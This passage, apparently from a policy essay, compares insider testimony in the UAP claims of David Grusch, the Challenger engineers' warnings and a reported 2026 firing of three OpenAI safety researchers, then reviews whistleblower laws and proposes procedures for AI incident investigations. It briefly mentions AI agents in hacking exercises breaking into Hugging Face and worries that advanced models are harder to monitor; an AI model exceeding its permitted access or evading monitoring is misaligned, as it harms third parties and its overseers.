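Kirkpatrick wrote in *Scientific American* in January 2024 that the claims of a hidden program came from a small group of believers and from secondhand or thirdhand stories, a pattern that AARO's history later called circular reporting. This plausibly explains how Grusch could have spoken to 40 people and still been wrong. But Kirkpatrick could not rule out that one of the 40 knew something AARO had missed.

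### Retaliation is a separate question

Whether Grusch's superiors retaliated against him has almost no bearing on whether the program exists. Investigators would look for retaliation in personnel files, dates and the treatment of similar employees, and for a hidden program in budgets, contracts and buildings.

Whistleblower laws usually require only that a person had reasonable grounds to believe their report, so an employer can break the law by punishing someone whose report was mistaken. But a correct warning doesn't make it illegal to dismiss someone for other conduct that would have gotten anyone fired.

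There seems to be no public finding on Grusch's retaliation complaint. If investigators upheld it, that would not prove that alien craft exist, though many people would take it as proof. Officials might have retaliated to protect an ordinary secret weapon, or because they resented him for going over their heads.

### The engineers who changed the *Challenger* inquiry

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its seven crew members. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the shuttle's booster rockets, had advised NASA not to launch until the temperature reached 53 degrees Fahrenheit. They feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters' joints. NASA officials challenged this advice, and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site,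 refused to sign the approval, so an executive in Utah signed it.

President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, which at first relied heavily on NASA's own inquiry. At a closed hearing on February 10, a NASA manager mentioned that Thiokol had raised concerns but had recommended launching. McDonald stood up at the back of the room and told the commissioners that Thiokol had first advised against launching. Within days Rogers announced that the decision process might have been flawed. He asked NASA to keep everyone involved in the decision off its investigating teams, and the commission took a much more active role.

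Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who had argued against the launch during the call, gave the commission his internal memos, including one from July 1985 in which he warned Thiokol's managers that a failure of the joint could lead to "a catastrophe of the highest order." Boisjoly and McDonald were describing events they had taken part in, and the commission could check their accounts with other people on the call and against the charts Thiokol had faxed to NASA. The commissioners also had separate evidence of the physical cause, including photographs of smoke at the joint and pieces of the wreckage.

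At least one insider's help stayed hidden for decades. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the commission, revealed that fellow commissioner Sally Ride had quietly given him NASA data on how O-rings behave in the cold. To protect the source, Kutyna steered the physicist Richard Feynman toward the subject without saying where the idea came from. Feynman then demonstrated the problem at a public hearing with a piece of O-ring and a glass of ice water.

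Both engineers had been right, but Thiokol reassigned them that spring. After Rogers rebuked the company and members of Congress threatened its contracts, Thiokol restored McDonald's standing and put him in charge of redesigning the joint. Some colleagues shunned Boisjoly, who went on leave with post-traumatic stress and did not return. His lawsuits against the company failed, and he spent much of his later life lecturing on engineering ethics.

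McDonald recovered his career because powerful people were watching, which few insiders can count on. *Challenger* can also make insiders' warnings look more reliable than they are. People remember these engineers because they were right, and nobody keeps a comparable record of engineers who opposed launches that went well.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own inquiry. Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

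OpenAI first said that the three researchers had handled sensitive information outside its established procedures (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites reports that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization, and that some of the information at issue concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

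The researchers replied on October 8 with a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight and advisory bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say they acted within "the working norms of the time." They deny leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to the news site *The Information*. They also say frightened former colleagues no longer know what the rules are.

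Each of the three also gave a separate explanation, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak says OpenAI told him, orally but not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter states that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

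OpenAI responded the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out," according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack.

Korbak could have been doing his job and still have sent METR something that a company rule prohibited. Outsiders cannot tell, because OpenAI has not said what he sent or which rule he broke. An outside reviewer could probably settle this quickly by comparing his messages with the policies in force when he wrote them. The comparison would not show whether the researchers are right that advanced models are becoming harder to monitor, which is a technical question.

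The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to limit outside auditors. OpenAI continued to work with METR, naming it as an embedded assessor in November. Its terms that month restricted how Apollo Research's assessors could talk to staff, but there is no public evidence that the dismissals were the reason.

Lawmakers took an interest at once. Congressman Greg Casar said it looked as though OpenAI was firing whistleblowers. At the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers at the company and to keep its model paused until independent oversight exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*).

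### What the law protects

Nolan quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, as saying that California law protects employees who raise concerns with the government or inside the company. Bullock knows of no law that protects disclosures to a private safety group, and he thinks there probably shouldn't be one. The researchers would have had a much stronger legal position if they had gone to the state attorney general, who was already investigating OpenAI and subpoenaed it that same week.

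| Law | Who is covered | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate |
| California's general whistleblower law | Employees | A suspected violation of law | Government, or someone inside the company with power to act |
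| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former workers | A breach of the AI Act | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited circumstances |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed in Congress in 2025 | Current and former employees and contractors | A violation of federal law, a security lapse, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal regulators, Congress or the company |

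Contractors have the least protection in California. An outside evaluator's staff may know as much about a dangerous model as the developer's employees, but SB 53 does not cover them. It also excludes employees whose jobs have nothing to do with safety, such as an accountant who sees an alarming message, although the general law may cover them if they suspect a crime.

It is harder to protect people who report conduct that is dangerous but legal. Suppose an engineer on call in June 2026 had told the attorney general that OpenAI should stop its hacking exercises. Before the agents broke into anything, the engineer might not have been able to name a law that OpenAI was breaking. SB 53 protects people who report dangers as well as violations, but only if the danger amounts to a catastrophic risk, and even the eventual attack on Hugging Face fell far short of that.

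The EU's whistleblower directive has covered reports about the AI Act since August 2026. It lets workers go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger to the public is imminent or obvious. Because the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, a worker could often report a neglected danger as a breach. It is doubtful, though, that a European court could do much for an engineer fired in San Francisco.

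In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that Congress should widen the federal proposals. They cite Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in stock by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had offered him little help. Soon afterward, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

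Congress could also remove existing protections. The draft framework from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would establish federal whistleblower protections but also override state laws on model development for three years, according to Semafor. The final wording would determine whether California's whistleblower protections survived.

### Taking an insider's testimony

Insiders should be able to report to an investigation board, or whoever else examines AI incidents, without going through their employer. Roger Boisjoly sent his 1985 warning about the space shuttle's booster joint to managers who had a launch schedule to keep, and the joint was still unsafe six months later. Reporting internally can be faster, since a company's managers can stop a test within minutes, but nobody should have to do it first. The board should also accept reports from contractors and outside evaluators.

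Someone with secret material needs to know in advance who is allowed to hear it. The board should publish the names or offices of its cleared staff and give each witness a signed letter confirming what those staff may receive. If Grusch doubted AARO's authority, such a letter from the inspector general who had received his complaint might have reassured him. In AI investigations, the law should bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop employees from talking to the cleared staff. Those staff should examine sensitive files in a secure room.

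The interviewer should then break the testimony into separate claims and record how the witness knows each one. For the insiders in these cases, part of the record might look like this:

| Claim | How the witness knew | What an investigator could check |
|---|---|---|
| Grusch: a hidden program has recovered alien craft | Mostly from other people, some of whom shared photographs and documents | The people, places and documents he named |
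| Grusch: officials refused him access to it | Directly | His requests and their replies |
| McDonald: Thiokol first advised against launching | Directly | Others on the call, and the faxed charts |
| Boisjoly: he had warned managers in 1985 | Directly | The memo |
| Korbak: OpenAI told him he was fired over METR | Directly, but only orally | Others at the meeting, and his messages to METR |

Investigators should trace hearsay to its origin by asking each new witness where they heard it, until they reach someone who was present or find that nobody was. Staff outside the investigation should handle any retaliation complaint, so that sympathy for a mistreated witness does not influence the search for causes.

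Investigators should give each witness a written answer by a fixed date, listing which claims they confirmed, which they refuted and which they could not check. If the answer contains secrets, the witness can read it in the secure room. SB 53 already requires large developers to give monthly updates to employees who report a danger internally, and the EU directive normally requires a response within three months. Without an answer, a witness may conclude that investigators have buried the report and take it to a journalist.

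Public findings should not comment on a witness's character. In his *Scientific American* article, Kirkpatrick called the best-known claimants "conspiracy-minded" and put the word "whistleblowers" in quotation marks. *What Really Happened at the Pentagon's Once-Hidden UFO Office?*, an opinion article by other authors in the same magazine, compares such beliefs to religion. Outside commentators can write what they like, but an investigator who does this may discourage the next witness, who could have better evidence. Havana syndrome patients felt insulted by a finding that did not even mention their honesty. Investigators sometimes have to decide whether a witness is lying, but they can publish the evidence without insulting the witness. AARO did this with the story of the officer and the alien craft by simply reporting the officer's denial.

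### Leaks and false claims

Employers raise a serious concern that strong protection encourages leaks. A small nonprofit may have weaker computer security than an AI company, so a well-meaning researcher who emails it the wrong diagram could expose the developer's network. A law that protected disclosures to any outsider would therefore go too far. Legislators could instead protect everything insiders tell the board's cleared staff, as well as conversations with an invited evaluator on subjects listed in its contract. Under such a contract, Korbak would have known what he could send METR. Disclosure to the press would remain a last resort, as it is in the EU.

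A secure channel may also prevent some leaks by giving worried employees another way to raise concerns, though there is little direct evidence of this. It would not stop someone who leaks for attention or revenge.

The evidence on false claims is somewhat better. In 2021, Aiyesha Dey and colleagues published a study of American lawsuits in which whistleblowers receive a share of the money the government recovers for fraud. Where court decisions had strengthened the incentive to sue, people filed more lawsuits, and a larger percentage of them settled. If the stronger incentive had mainly attracted baseless claims, that percentage should have fallen. But companies settle some weak cases, and a cash reward for exposing fraud is quite different from job protection for an AI researcher. The law can also deny protection to people who knowingly lie, and the EU directive requires member states to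 penalize them.

Some employees may report a problem mainly because they expect to be fired and want protection. SB 53 makes this tactic more attractive because, once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A company can meet this demanding standard if it documents misconduct when it happens, applies the same rules to everyone and gives the employee its reasons in writing.
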